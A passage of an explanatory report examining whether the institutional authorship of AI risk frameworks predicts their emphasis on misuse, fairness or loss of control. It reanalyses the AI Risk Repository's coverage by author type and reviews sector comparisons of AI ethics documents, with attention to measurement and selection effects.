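# How authorship by industry, academia and government shapes which risks AI frameworks stress

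## What is an AI risk framework, and how is its emphasis measured?

A risk framework is any document that sorts the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories. Companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations all publish them. Some are catalogues for researchers and auditors, while others are laws or a company's rules for testing its own models.

People often claim that an author's institution predicts which risks a framework stresses. On this view, companies put misuse first, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Academics put fairness first, along with other societal harms such as job loss, concentrated power or less reliable information. Safety researchers, who study severe failures of advanced AI, put loss of control first, meaning harm from AI systems that act against human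 intentions and that people cannot reliably correct or stop.

The claim that companies stress misuse could mean that misuse is the top risk in a typical company document, or only that it takes up a larger share of company documents than of university ones. Suppose companies gave 30% of their entries to misuse and 50% to fairness, while universities gave 10% to misuse and 70% to fairness. Fairness would come first in both groups, but the share given to misuse would be three times as large in company documents.

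To test either reading, a researcher needs a set of documents not picked to fit the conclusion, an author type for each document, one set of risk categories for all of them, and a measure of emphasis. The researcher's choice of each can change the result.

### Frameworks, syntheses and document types

This report uses a broad definition of a risk framework. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower one for its database, which included documents that mainly propose a classification of AI risks across several sectors and excluded those on a single category of risk or on the process of assessing risk. That rule suits research catalogues better than laws and company testing rules, because much of the text in those laws and rules is procedure. Yet these are the documents in which governments and companies commit someone to act.

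*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) separates a risk (a possible bad outcome, with some likelihood and severity) from a hazard (the source of that outcome) and a harm (the outcome itself). Frameworks use the word "risk" for all three. Discrimination is a harm, and a model's ability to help design a pathogen is a hazard, so one author may list the source of a problem and another the outcome, even if they share the same worry.

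A synthesis is a study that collects many frameworks by stated rules and compares or combines them. For example, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares government regulations with company policies and extracts a common list of risk types. The stated rules matter because a few hand-picked company documents about misuse would not show that companies in general stress it.

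Frameworks also differ in purpose, and this report covers five types. A research taxonomy classifies risks for study or audit. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* by Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), for example, has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. A statement of ethics principles, such as the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, sets out values that AI should respect. In a company safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework from the South Korean internet company NAVER has only two categories, loss of control and misuse. A usage policy, such as OpenAI's, lists what customers may not do with a model. Law and official guidance range from the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, to the Generative AI Profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary.

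Document type can produce the pattern in the common claim regardless of the author's institution. A usage policy consists of prohibitions on customers, so most of it will concern misuse, whoever writes it. Comparing company usage policies with university taxonomies will therefore show companies stressing misuse, but mainly because of the type of document. Other company documents look different. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) lists a DeepMind taxonomy among the most widely used, and malicious use is one of that taxonomy's six groups, along with toxicity, misinformation and socioeconomic harm. In the NAVER framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), loss of control comes before misuse. Two documents are weak evidence about companies in general, but they show why any comparison should record document type separately.

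### Assigning an author type

Author type is the kind of institution behind a document, which can be a company, a government or intergovernmental body, a university, or a non-governmental organisation. For a law or a company policy, the issuing organisation determines the author type. Research papers are harder to classify because they often have authors from several institutions and no single issuer. In those cases, a reviewer can use the first author's affiliation or the funder.

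These rules give three different answers for the paper by François and colleagues, which came out of a 2024 meeting on open AI models and groups risks under five headings: child safety, content safety, bias and discrimination, privacy, and attacks on the model. It is a university document if classified by its first author, who works at Columbia University. Classifying it by issuer or by funder gives a tie between university and non-profit, because Columbia hosted and funded the work together with Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Counting the twenty authors by first-listed affiliation puts non-profits first, with nine authors at Mozilla and other non-profits, six at universities, four at companies and one in government.

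François and colleagues concentrated on the concerns of developers who build with open models, and left AI's effects on work, education and the environment for later research. If frameworks are classified by first author, theirs is an academic framework with little on societal harm beyond bias, which is weak evidence against the common claim that academic frameworks stress societal harm. If they are classified by a headcount of authors, it is no longer in the academic group and doesn't bear on that claim. François and colleagues think the taxonomies they drew on "likely overrepresent the perspectives" of AI developers, but they did not measure this.

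Knowing who funded a framework doesn't necessarily show who chose its categories. Slattery and colleagues, for instance, state that their funder, Coefficient Giving, had no role in the design or analysis.

"Safety researcher" should not be on the list of author types. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,780 AI safety papers, partly from a list of organisations known for such work. The list includes companies (Anthropic, OpenAI), a university laboratory (Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab), non-profits (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety) and a government body (the UK AI Security Institute). Kasirzadeh has posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. The three groups in the common claim therefore overlap. For example, an Anthropic paper on loss of control is both company work and safety research.

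Sorting researchers by topic avoids the overlap but introduces circularity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, scored 6,442 conference papers by the share of each paper's safety and ethics keywords that were safety keywords. A score of 1 marked a pure safety paper and 0 a pure ethics paper; only 609 papers fell in between. This method suits their question of how often the two communities collaborate, but it cannot test whether safety researchers stress loss of control, because they were placed in the safety group for writing about such subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly avoid this problem by starting from organisations, but they also used an earlier collection of AI safety papers that had been selected by topic.

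### Four measures of emphasis

A framework's coverage is the set of risk categories it mentions, and its emphasis is the weight it gives to each. Researchers can measure emphasis in at least four ways, and the first measures little more than coverage.

Presence measures whether a category appears in a document. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in the technical documentation of seven developers' models from 2022 to 2025. They found discrimination and hate speech from the start, while cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats gained attention over the last two years of the period. This fits poorly with the idea that companies care about misuse and leave fairness to academics. But Chalkidis and Søgaard counted any discussion, evaluation or intention to mitigate, whether or not the developer then did anything about the risk. A category's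 absence is more informative, provided that the document does not cover the same risk under another name. For example, GovAI, a research organisation, asked NIST to add loss of control and labour automation, among other risks, in its *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*.

Share of entries is the number of entries on a risk divided by the total number of entries. Dividing by the total can reverse a comparison, as it does for the research output counted in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Between January 2020 and March 2025, the universities in its sample produced 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 255. But those papers made up about 14% of the universities' 3,140 papers on generative AI and about 20% of the companies' 1,272.

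A risk's share also depends on how finely an author divides the subject. GovAI asked NIST for more granular definitions of risks. An author who did this for only one risk, splitting it into three entries, would raise its share without being more worried about it. Counts also don't measure how likely or severe a risk is, a limit that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in their own database.

A depth score is a reader's judgement, rather than a count, of how fully a document treats each risk. Schiff and colleagues, for instance, used a scale from 0 to 2 for AI ethics documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used percentages, and gave NAVER 25% for its coverage of known risks. NAVER included loss of control and biochemical weapons, but it left out nuclear and radiological risks and manipulation, and it did not divide loss of control into more specific risks.

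Graders disagree, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade ethics and safety papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engage with the other field and how far they integrate the two. They then graded 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own grades, so the higher figures don't reflect independent grading.

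Consequence is what a document requires someone to do about a risk. Company safety frameworks suit this measure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes them as processes that define high-risk capability thresholds and attach risk assessments and mitigations to those thresholds. Most research taxonomies include none of these. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise almost all of them for only listing risks, and every risk in such a list scores zero for consequence. Comparing company safety frameworks with university taxonomies on this measure would therefore show a difference in document type before it showed any effect of authorship.

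A hypothetical framework with 20 entries illustrates how the measures can differ. Ten entries cover fairness, six cover misuse and four cover loss of control, but only a finding of misuse or loss-of-control risk can halt a model's release.

| Measure | Fairness | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of entries | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Consequence | None | Can halt a release | Can halt a release |

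The three risks are equal on presence. Fairness ranks first on share of entries and last on consequence. The depth score can't be settled without the text, since ten one-line entries on fairness could score lower than four pages on loss of control. If a company had published this framework, two critics could both count correctly and still cite it as proof of opposite claims, one that companies stress fairness and the other that they neglect it.

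The share is also easy to change. If the company merges its ten fairness entries into two and changes nothing else, the total falls to 12. Fairness then drops from first place to last, from 50% to 17%, while misuse rises to 50% and loss of control to 33%.

Researchers who combine several frameworks must also choose whether to average their percentages or pool their entries. Suppose one company's framework has 20 entries, six of them on misuse, and a second company's has five, four of them on misuse. The average of the two misuse shares (30% and 80%) is 55%, but if the entries are pooled, misuse accounts for 10 of 25, or 40%. Pooling gives longer frameworks more weight, while averaging weights each framework equally.

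## Who wrote the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository, and what do they cover?

The AI Risk Repository sorts the risks from 74 frameworks, chosen by stated rules, into one set of categories. This makes it a good starting point for testing whether a framework's authorship affects which risks it stresses. Universities produced 40 of the frameworks, companies produced 15, and almost all the others came from governments, the United Nations or non-governmental organisations.

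Slattery and colleagues did not compare these groups. Their main text has no breakdown by author type. Their supplement lists each document's author type in one table and the risks it covers in another, but doesn't combine the two. This report's tally combines them for three risks. It gives some support to the view that companies cover misuse more often than universities do, and none to the view that companies leave fairness to academics.

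### What the database contains

Slattery and colleagues searched the research index Scopus and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024, then followed citations and asked experts what the search had missed. This gave them 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts in an order set by software that learned from their decisions. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant papers were no longer appearing, and left the other 9,343 unscreened. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025 they received recommendations for another 122 documents, of which 31 met the criteria for inclusion.

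The 74 documents consist of 25 journal articles, 26 preprints, 8 conference papers and 15 reports. All but five appeared after 2020. Most are research taxonomies, so the database mainly shows what researchers at each kind of institution write. It contains few of the rules that companies and governments publish.

The team extracted 1,725 entries from these documents. Each entry links to its source, a quotation and a page number, according to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a guide from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository. Broad categories and their subcategories are counted separately, so "Privacy risks" and a more specific entry on leaking sensitive information count as two entries even when they come from the same document.

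Longer frameworks also supply more entries. Slattery and colleagues released the first version of the database in August 2024, with 777 entries from 43 frameworks, or about 18 each. The 31 frameworks added since then account for most of the increase to 1,725 entries, or about 31 each if the original entries did not change. Any percentage of all entries therefore gives the newer frameworks extra weight. It also helps to check which version a figure refers to, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website still gives the number of frameworks as 65.

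The team could place 1,506 of the entries (87%) in seven domains, which it divided into 24 subdomains. The rest lacked detail or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
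| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |

AI system safety comes first on both measures, but the domain covers more than loss of control. It also includes unreliable systems, which account for 8% of all entries, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The subdomain closest to loss of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", has 7% of entries. Unfair discrimination has 6%, and cyberattacks and weapons have 5%. The three risks in the common claim therefore have nearly equal shares at the subdomain level.

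Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the repository's documents, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, and AI pursuing its own goals in 49%. The median document covers 8 of the 24 risk subdomains, and the range is 1 to 20. Omissions are therefore normal for every author type, and a missing risk does not by itself show that an institution has a blind spot.

### Coverage by author type

In the tally, those three subdomains stand for fairness, misuse and loss of control. Author types come from the supplement, which records the first author's affiliation and the kind of organisation. The tally covers 72 of the 74 documents, because the other two contain no risks that the team could code. For two of those 72, the entry for discrimination is inferred from the document's total number of subdomains.

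| Author type | Documents | Unfair discrimination | Cyberattacks and weapons | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 15 | 10 (67%) | 11 (73%) | 4 (27%) |
| University | 39 | 22 (56%) | 18 (46%) | 20 (51%) |
| Government or United Nations | 6 | 6 (100%) | 4 (67%) | 5 (83%) |
| Non-governmental organisation | 11 | 7 (64%) | 9 (82%) | 5 (45%) |
| Mixed (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
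| All | 72 | 45 (63%) | 43 (60%) | 35 (49%) |

Thirteen of the 15 company documents and all but two of the university documents are research papers, so document type is unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. Most other comparisons lack this advantage.

The counts narrowly support the claim if it means that company documents cover misuse most often and university documents cover fairness most often. Among companies, one more document covers cyberattacks and weapons than covers discrimination. Among universities, two more documents cover discrimination than cover AI pursuing its own goals. If the claim is about differences between the groups, the results are mixed. Companies cover cyberattacks and weapons more often than universities do (73% against 46%), but they also cover discrimination slightly more often. Universities cover AI pursuing its own goals about twice as often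 as companies do.

There are so few company documents that even large gaps could be due to chance. If author type made no difference to coverage, a gap at least as large as the one for cyberattacks and weapons would still occur about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The probability is about the same for the gap on AI's own goals.

The result for misuse also depends on how broadly misuse is defined. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons excludes fraud, disinformation and surveillance, which fall under other subdomains. When all of these are counted as misuse, 14 of the 15 company documents cover it, compared with 24 of the 39 university documents (62%). A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This is the best evidence in the tally for the common claim, but it is one of several comparisons on the same documents,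 and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look this strong by chance.

Part of the gap arises because company documents cover more subdomains on average (10.1, against 7.1 for university documents), so they are more likely to mention almost any risk. A rough correction is to count each time a document covers a subdomain as one case, then calculate each risk's share of the cases for companies and for universities. Cyberattacks and weapons make up 11 of 151 cases in company documents (7%) and 18 of 277 in university documents (6%), which removes most of the difference. On the wider definition, misuse makes up 21% of cases in company documents and 16% in university documents, so some difference remains. The correction widens the gap on AI's own goals, which make up 3% of cases for companies and 7% for universities.

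DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, also has a large effect on the company results, because it produced six of the 15 company documents and all six cover cyberattacks and weapons. Among the other nine, discrimination comes first, with seven documents covering it. Five cover cyberattacks and weapons, and two cover AI pursuing its own goals. On the wider definition, eight of the nine cover misuse, so DeepMind does not explain why company documents cover misuse so often.

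The six DeepMind documents are not independent either. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of them, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two cover the same 13 subdomains, and the third covers those 13 and two more. Counting these three separately treats one team's evolving taxonomy as three pieces of evidence about companies.

The author labels are inconsistent, but they are less of a problem for this comparison. The supplement labels the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as a university. It labels the *International AI Safety Report* as the work of a non-governmental organisation in 2024 and of a university in 2025, because the first author's listed affiliation changed from Mila, a Quebec research institute, to the Université de Montréal. The label for a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons also changes between versions, from non-governmental organisation to company. Relabelling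 the Center for AI Safety's document would change each university percentage by less than two points.

The bigger difficulty is that the university group contains two research communities. Several of the university documents that cover AI pursuing its own goals are surveys of AI alignment or of the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks). Safety researchers at universities therefore raise the academic figure for loss of control. We can't conclude from that high figure that academics in general stress this risk, or from the low company figure that safety researchers in companies ignore it.

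### The 20 most cited frameworks

Widely used frameworks may matter more than rarely read ones. Slattery and colleagues list the 20 most cited documents, with citation counts from November 2025. Twelve have a first author affiliated with a university, seven with a company and one with a non-profit.

| Author type | Documents | Unfair discrimination | Cyberattacks and weapons | AI pursuing its own goals |
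|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| University | 12 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Non-profit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The company documents here cover fairness more often than they cover misuse, and more often than the university documents cover fairness. Four of the five university documents that cover AI pursuing its own goals are about alignment, artificial general intelligence or how AI could become dangerous, and none of those four covers discrimination. The academic column thus combines authors with quite different interests, and its average doesn't describe either those four documents or the other university documents well.

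These 20 documents are a poor sample of influential frameworks. The list omits seven reports by organisations because Google Scholar did not index them, and it contains no government documents. Raw citation counts also favour older papers. The list is better evidence of which taxonomies researchers cite. Four of the seven company documents are from DeepMind, and those four received about a third of the list's citations, which suggests that company authors have considerable influence on academic work about AI risk.

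Samples this small can rule out only strong versions of the claim. Companies as a group don't ignore fairness, since 10 of their 15 documents cover it, as do six of the seven most cited. Universities don't leave misuse and loss of control to others, since about half of their documents cover each. The samples can't reliably measure the size of any gap, and they show only whether a document covers a risk.

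### What the selection rules leave out

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of risk, so they excluded documents about a single sector, location or AI tool, and documents that only discuss other people's frameworks. They also excluded book chapters, theses and commentaries. After registering their research plan in April 2024, they further excluded documents on only one category of risk and documents on sources of risk or the process of assessing it. They said they did this to keep only the most relevant documents.

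The repository excludes documents about a single risk, which probably removes a lot of academic work on fairness. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a document solely about types of unfair decision-making. A researcher who spends her career on bias in hiring software may never write a general taxonomy of AI risks, so her work would not appear in the university figures. The same rule removes papers solely on bioweapons or loss of control. The database does not count the excluded papers by topic, so it can't show which subject loses most. It can show how often general frameworks mention a risk, but not how much attention each institution gives that risk across all its work.

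The team applied the rule flexibly. Two of the included documents cover only one subdomain each, one on harm to animals from AI and the other on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The database also includes DeepMind's 2024 taxonomy of generative AI misuse, and every addition like it raises the company figure for misuse.

Excluding work on risk assessment affects company documents even more. The database contains none of the three best-known company safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The team knew of them, since the paper's introduction cites all three in a passage on company plans that may cover relatively few risks. They mostly describe procedures, so the rule would probably exclude them. The closest document in the database is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*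 (2025) from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, though the supplement does not label it as a company document. It covers cyberattacks, weapons and AI pursuing its own goals, but not discrimination.

If the database had admitted ten company safety frameworks that covered cyberattacks and weapons but not discrimination, company coverage of cyberattacks and weapons would have risen from 73% to 84%, and coverage of discrimination would have fallen from 67% to 40%. The common claim would look much stronger, although no company had changed its views. Excluding such frameworks keeps the comparison of research papers consistent but makes the company figures incomplete.

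The team also limited the database to documents in English, because finding and translating others would have taken too many resources. China still accounts for 11 of the 74 documents by corresponding author, behind the United States with 22 and the United Kingdom with 14. But these Chinese documents were all available in English, and they may differ from what Chinese institutions publish for readers at home. Findings from this database about governments or academics therefore apply mainly to those who write for an English-speaking audience.

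The risks a document covers also varied with how the team found it. Of the 74 documents, 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from following citations and 40 from recommendations by experts and others. Unfair discrimination appears in 17 of the 21 search documents (81%), but in only 22 of the 39 recommended documents with codable risks (56%). Cyberattacks and weapons appear in 10 of the 21 search documents (48%) and 27 of the 39 recommended ones (69%). These gaps are about as large as the largest ones between companies and universities.

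The company documents show the same pattern. All seven found through the keyword search cover discrimination, and four cover cyberattacks and weapons. Of the six found through recommendations, two cover discrimination and five cover cyberattacks and weapons. Whether companies appear to stress discrimination more than cyberattacks and weapons therefore depends on how their documents were found.

Timing may explain part of this, because many of the recommended documents are newer and concern about weapons and cyberattacks may have grown. The people making recommendations may also have known the safety literature better than the fairness literature. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Recommendations did improve the database's coverage of government documents, supplying four of the six. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists one of them, a UK discussion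 paper on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI that informed the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

### Where the categories came from

The repository's own categories also come from particular authors and institutions. Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which a team tries to sort its material into an existing classification and then changes the classification to accommodate whatever does not fit. This is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery's team acknowledges that the starting classification influences how everything else looks.

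The repository's domain taxonomy started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The repository team chose it because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in the review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and Weidinger and colleagues had revised it over several publications. These criteria are reasonable, but selecting by citations favors frameworks that are already well known, and the choice gave a company's taxonomy a large role in how the repository describes other frameworks.

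One team member tested the taxonomy on a sample of 100 risks. Most of those that did not fit concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, or competition and poor governance. The team therefore added AI system safety as a seventh domain. It is now the largest, with 26% of all entries, and it contains the subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals. The company's original categories had no proper place for loss of control.

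DeepMind's documents may also look broader than they are because most of the repository's subdomains derive from categories in the Weidinger taxonomy. The taxonomy's three versions therefore match the subdomains well, covering 13, 13 and 15 of them, against a median of 8 overall. A framework that divides the subject differently might be just as detailed and still fall into fewer subdomains. Without the three DeepMind papers, company documents would cover 9.2 subdomains on average, still above the university figure of 7.1.

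Decisions about category boundaries moved risks between the groups in the common claim. An early revision gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subdomain under AI system capability and safety, but the final scheme places them mainly under misuse. Slattery and colleagues explain that such weapons can fail in unintended ways, but that most of the risk comes from deliberate decisions by the people who control them. Both placements are defensible. Under the final one, a document that raises concerns about autonomous weapons counts towards misuse.

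Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or deception, raise a similar problem. The team first grouped them with AI pursuing its own goals, but later gave them a separate subdomain because the original one mixed how an AI system behaves with what it can do. DeepMind's *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) falls into this subdomain and the one on cyberattacks and weapons, so it counts toward misuse but not loss of control in the tally. Counting dangerous capabilities as loss of control would raise the company total from four to five and the university total from 20 to 21, which would hardly change the gap between the groups.

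The repository's second scheme classifies the causes of risks. Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks describe how a risk arises while others describe the resulting harm, and they could not fit both kinds into one list. They based the causal scheme on *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville. They chose it because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, and defined its categories well enough to use.

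Yampolskiy asked whether an AI system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause is deliberate human action, human error, the environment or the system itself. The repository's team turned this into three questions about each risk: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option.

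The three risks in the common claim get quite different answers. In the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, 75% of entries describe intentional human action. For unfair discrimination, 64% describe an unintended result of an AI system's actions. For AI pursuing its own goals, 51% describe an AI system bringing about a result it was pursuing.

The scheme can also make responsibility look simpler than it is. The coders recorded an AI system as the cause in 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination, and a human in 13%. Yet the supplement emphasises, in its description of discrimination, that human beliefs influence every part of how people design, build and use AI. The figures reflect the wording of the original frameworks, because the coders recorded each risk as its author had presented it. Slattery and colleagues accept that dividing causes between humans and AI simplifies cases where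 both play a part.

Most of this classification depended on individual judgement. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. If a risk could belong in several subdomains, the reviewer chose the most relevant one. Disinformation, for instance, could count as misinformation or as misuse. The team has not tested whether people outside the project would classify new risks the same way, but it recommends such a test.

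The paper states that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, had no role in the work, including the collection, interpretation and reporting of the data. It also discloses that two of its ten authors, James Dao and Soroush Pour, work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks, and says this did not influence the study's design, classifications or conclusions. Other members of the team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

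Members of the repository team helped write at least three of the 74 frameworks. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on a taxonomy of systemic risks, and Stephen Casper contributed to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and to a survey of unsolved problems in making language models safe. All three were added through recommendations, and each covers discrimination, cyberattacks and weapons, and AI pursuing its own goals. Removing them would lower the share of frameworks that cover each risk by only about two percentage points.

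## What did comparisons of AI ethics documents by sector find?

The AI Risk Repository consists mainly of research papers. An earlier group of studies examined the ethics principles, guidelines and policy strategies that organisations published in their own name, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Three of them compared sectors, and one also scored how fully each document discussed each topic. Their results do not fit the common claim well. Company documents from those years gave high priority to fairness and transparency, non-governmental organisations wrote more about misuse than companies did, and few documents from any sector covered loss of control in much detail.

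### The case for a consensus

Early reviews mostly focused on whether the documents agreed with one another. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies issued 19, government agencies 18, and academic and research institutions nine. The team found eleven recurring principles. None appeared in all 84 documents, but the team concluded that a global convergence was emerging around five: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

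Categories this broad make agreement easy to find. Non-maleficence, for example, combines safety with security, so documents about hackers and documents about unreliable software both count towards it. Jobin and colleagues also stressed that the documents diverged on what the principles meant and how organisations should carry them out. Some of these differences were between sectors. Companies tended to propose technical solutions for transparency, while data protection offices and non-profits favoured audits. Companies wrote about fairness and bias but referred to discrimination much less often. Public bodies emphasised AI's effects on the labour market.

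### How Schiff and colleagues scored 112 documents

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* that the search for consensus can hide both different priorities and topics that everyone leaves out. Their study is the most direct test of the common claim for this type of document.

The team gathered 224 candidate documents, checked for omissions against Jobin's 84, and kept 112 from 25 countries. All appeared in English, or in a usable English translation, between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies produced 54, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations 32. The team included principles, frameworks, guidelines and policy strategies, and generally excluded laws, industry standards, academic research and documents on a single application, such as self-driving cars.

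For each document, two coders separately scored 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent and 1 if the document mentioned it only in passing. It scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document did at least two of the following: define it, explain its importance, or make recommendations about it. The coders then spent more than 40 hours resolving their disagreements. Schiff was one of the two coders for every document, which made the scoring more consistent but let one person's judgement influence all 112 sets of scores.

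| | Government | Non-governmental | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Breadth (topics covered, out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth (average score over all 25 topics) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Topics with a score of 2 (calculated) | 8.9 | 10 | 7 |

The last row follows from the two above it. A passing mention scores one point and a full discussion scores two, so subtracting the number of topics covered from a document's total score gives the number of full discussions. The average company document scored 19 points (25 times 0.76) across 12 topics, so it discussed seven fully and mentioned five in passing.

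About three-quarters of company documents came from a closed process, such as a single organisation or a small committee, while about three-quarters of government documents had wider input, and half involved many organisations or people. More than half of the government documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with about a third of non-governmental documents and a fifth of company ones.

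### What each sector stressed

The five highest-ranked topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Schiff and colleagues found that all three sectors treated these as important, which supports Jobin's reading. They then looked for differences by comparing each topic's average score across sectors and its rank within each sector, which correspond to the two readings of the common claim.

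Company documents rarely scored highest on any topic because they covered fewer topics overall. Relative to other topics, they gave unusually high priority to social responsibility and trust. They also emphasised bias and fairness, transparency, consent and autonomy, and deception and manipulation. The team did not single out misuse as a company priority.

Government documents put more weight on unemployment and economic growth than documents from other sectors did. Their emphasis on unemployment made governments the sector that most clearly stressed at least one societal harm. But growth is a benefit governments hope to gain from AI, so a high score for it does not measure concern about risk. The team did not find that governments also paid more attention to inequality or human rights.

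Non-governmental documents covered the widest range of concerns. They gave more attention than company documents to accountability, misinformation, explainability, and misuse and hostile use. They gave more attention than government documents to bias and fairness, deception and manipulation, and cultural sensitivity.

The result for misuse runs against the common claim, but companies' lower score could partly reflect the general gap between the sectors. Their average score across all topics was about a quarter below that of non-governmental organisations, so they would probably have scored lower on misuse even if they had no particular lack of interest in it. The team used regressions to test total breadth and depth, but based its conclusions about individual topics on comparisons of scores and ranks. Because fraud is a form of deception, a wider definition of misuse might also include some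 discussion of deception and manipulation, which companies did emphasise. The results are better evidence that companies did not put misuse first than that non-governmental organisations were much more concerned about it.

Documents from every sector gave little attention to loss of control. The closest of the 25 topics, artificial general intelligence and existential threats, was among the six least covered, along with misinformation and psychological impacts. Most of the documents that discussed it argued that the threat was uncertain or unrealistic. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2016 report from the US president's office and a 2018 Austrian government document as examples. Documents that dismissed the risk still counted as covering it, so even the low score overstates how many authors were worried.

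### How length and document type affect the comparison

Company documents were about a third as long as the others but covered about three-quarters as many topics, so their narrower range may reflect short documents as much as narrow concerns. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that how an organisation chooses to present its priorities is itself meaningful. Their argument is reasonable for judging how seriously companies took the exercise, but less helpful for comparing particular risks, because an author may choose a short format without having any view about misuse or fairness.

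Length matters less for depth, since the gap mostly disappears when the calculation leaves out absent topics. All three sectors then score between 1.5 and 1.63. Similarly, the calculated row in the table shows that companies fully discussed 58% of the topics they raised, compared with 54% for governments and 65% for non-governmental organisations. On this measure, companies discussed fewer topics but in no less depth than governments.

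However, the scoring rule favours companies in this comparison. To avoid penalising short documents, the team judged depth relative to length, so a clear one-sentence principle in a one-page code could score 2, the same as a chapter in a government report. The adjusted scores therefore show that companies gave their chosen topics a prominent place, but not that they wrote as much about them as other sectors did.

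The sectors also produce different types of documents. The government group includes national AI strategies, such as those of Spain and Malta, which are partly economic plans and can be expected to discuss growth and jobs. Company documents more often told customers and other outsiders about the company's priorities and practices. The study does not separate the effect of sector from the effect of these different purposes.

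The study offers almost no evidence for the part of the claim about academics. The team excluded most academic research, where university authors publish most of their work on AI risk. It counted the remaining university documents as non-governmental because they had similar goals and came from similar processes. The non-governmental average therefore combines university centres, professional associations and advocacy groups.

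Some documents also have issuers from several sectors. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in Jobin's collection, lists research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, two non-profits and OpenAI among its issuers. Schiff's team assigned each document to the sector of its first organisation, which would make this report non-governmental. When the team moved a few organisations to other sectors, its main results barely changed. The team has released its data as the *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so another researcher could try separating the university documents from the rest.

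### Two more comparisons by sector

In the earliest of the three comparisons, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 proposals, of which 13 came from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, four from governments and ten from industry. They chose keywords for ten topics, used software that measures similarity between words to add related terms, and compared how often each topic came up in the three groups.

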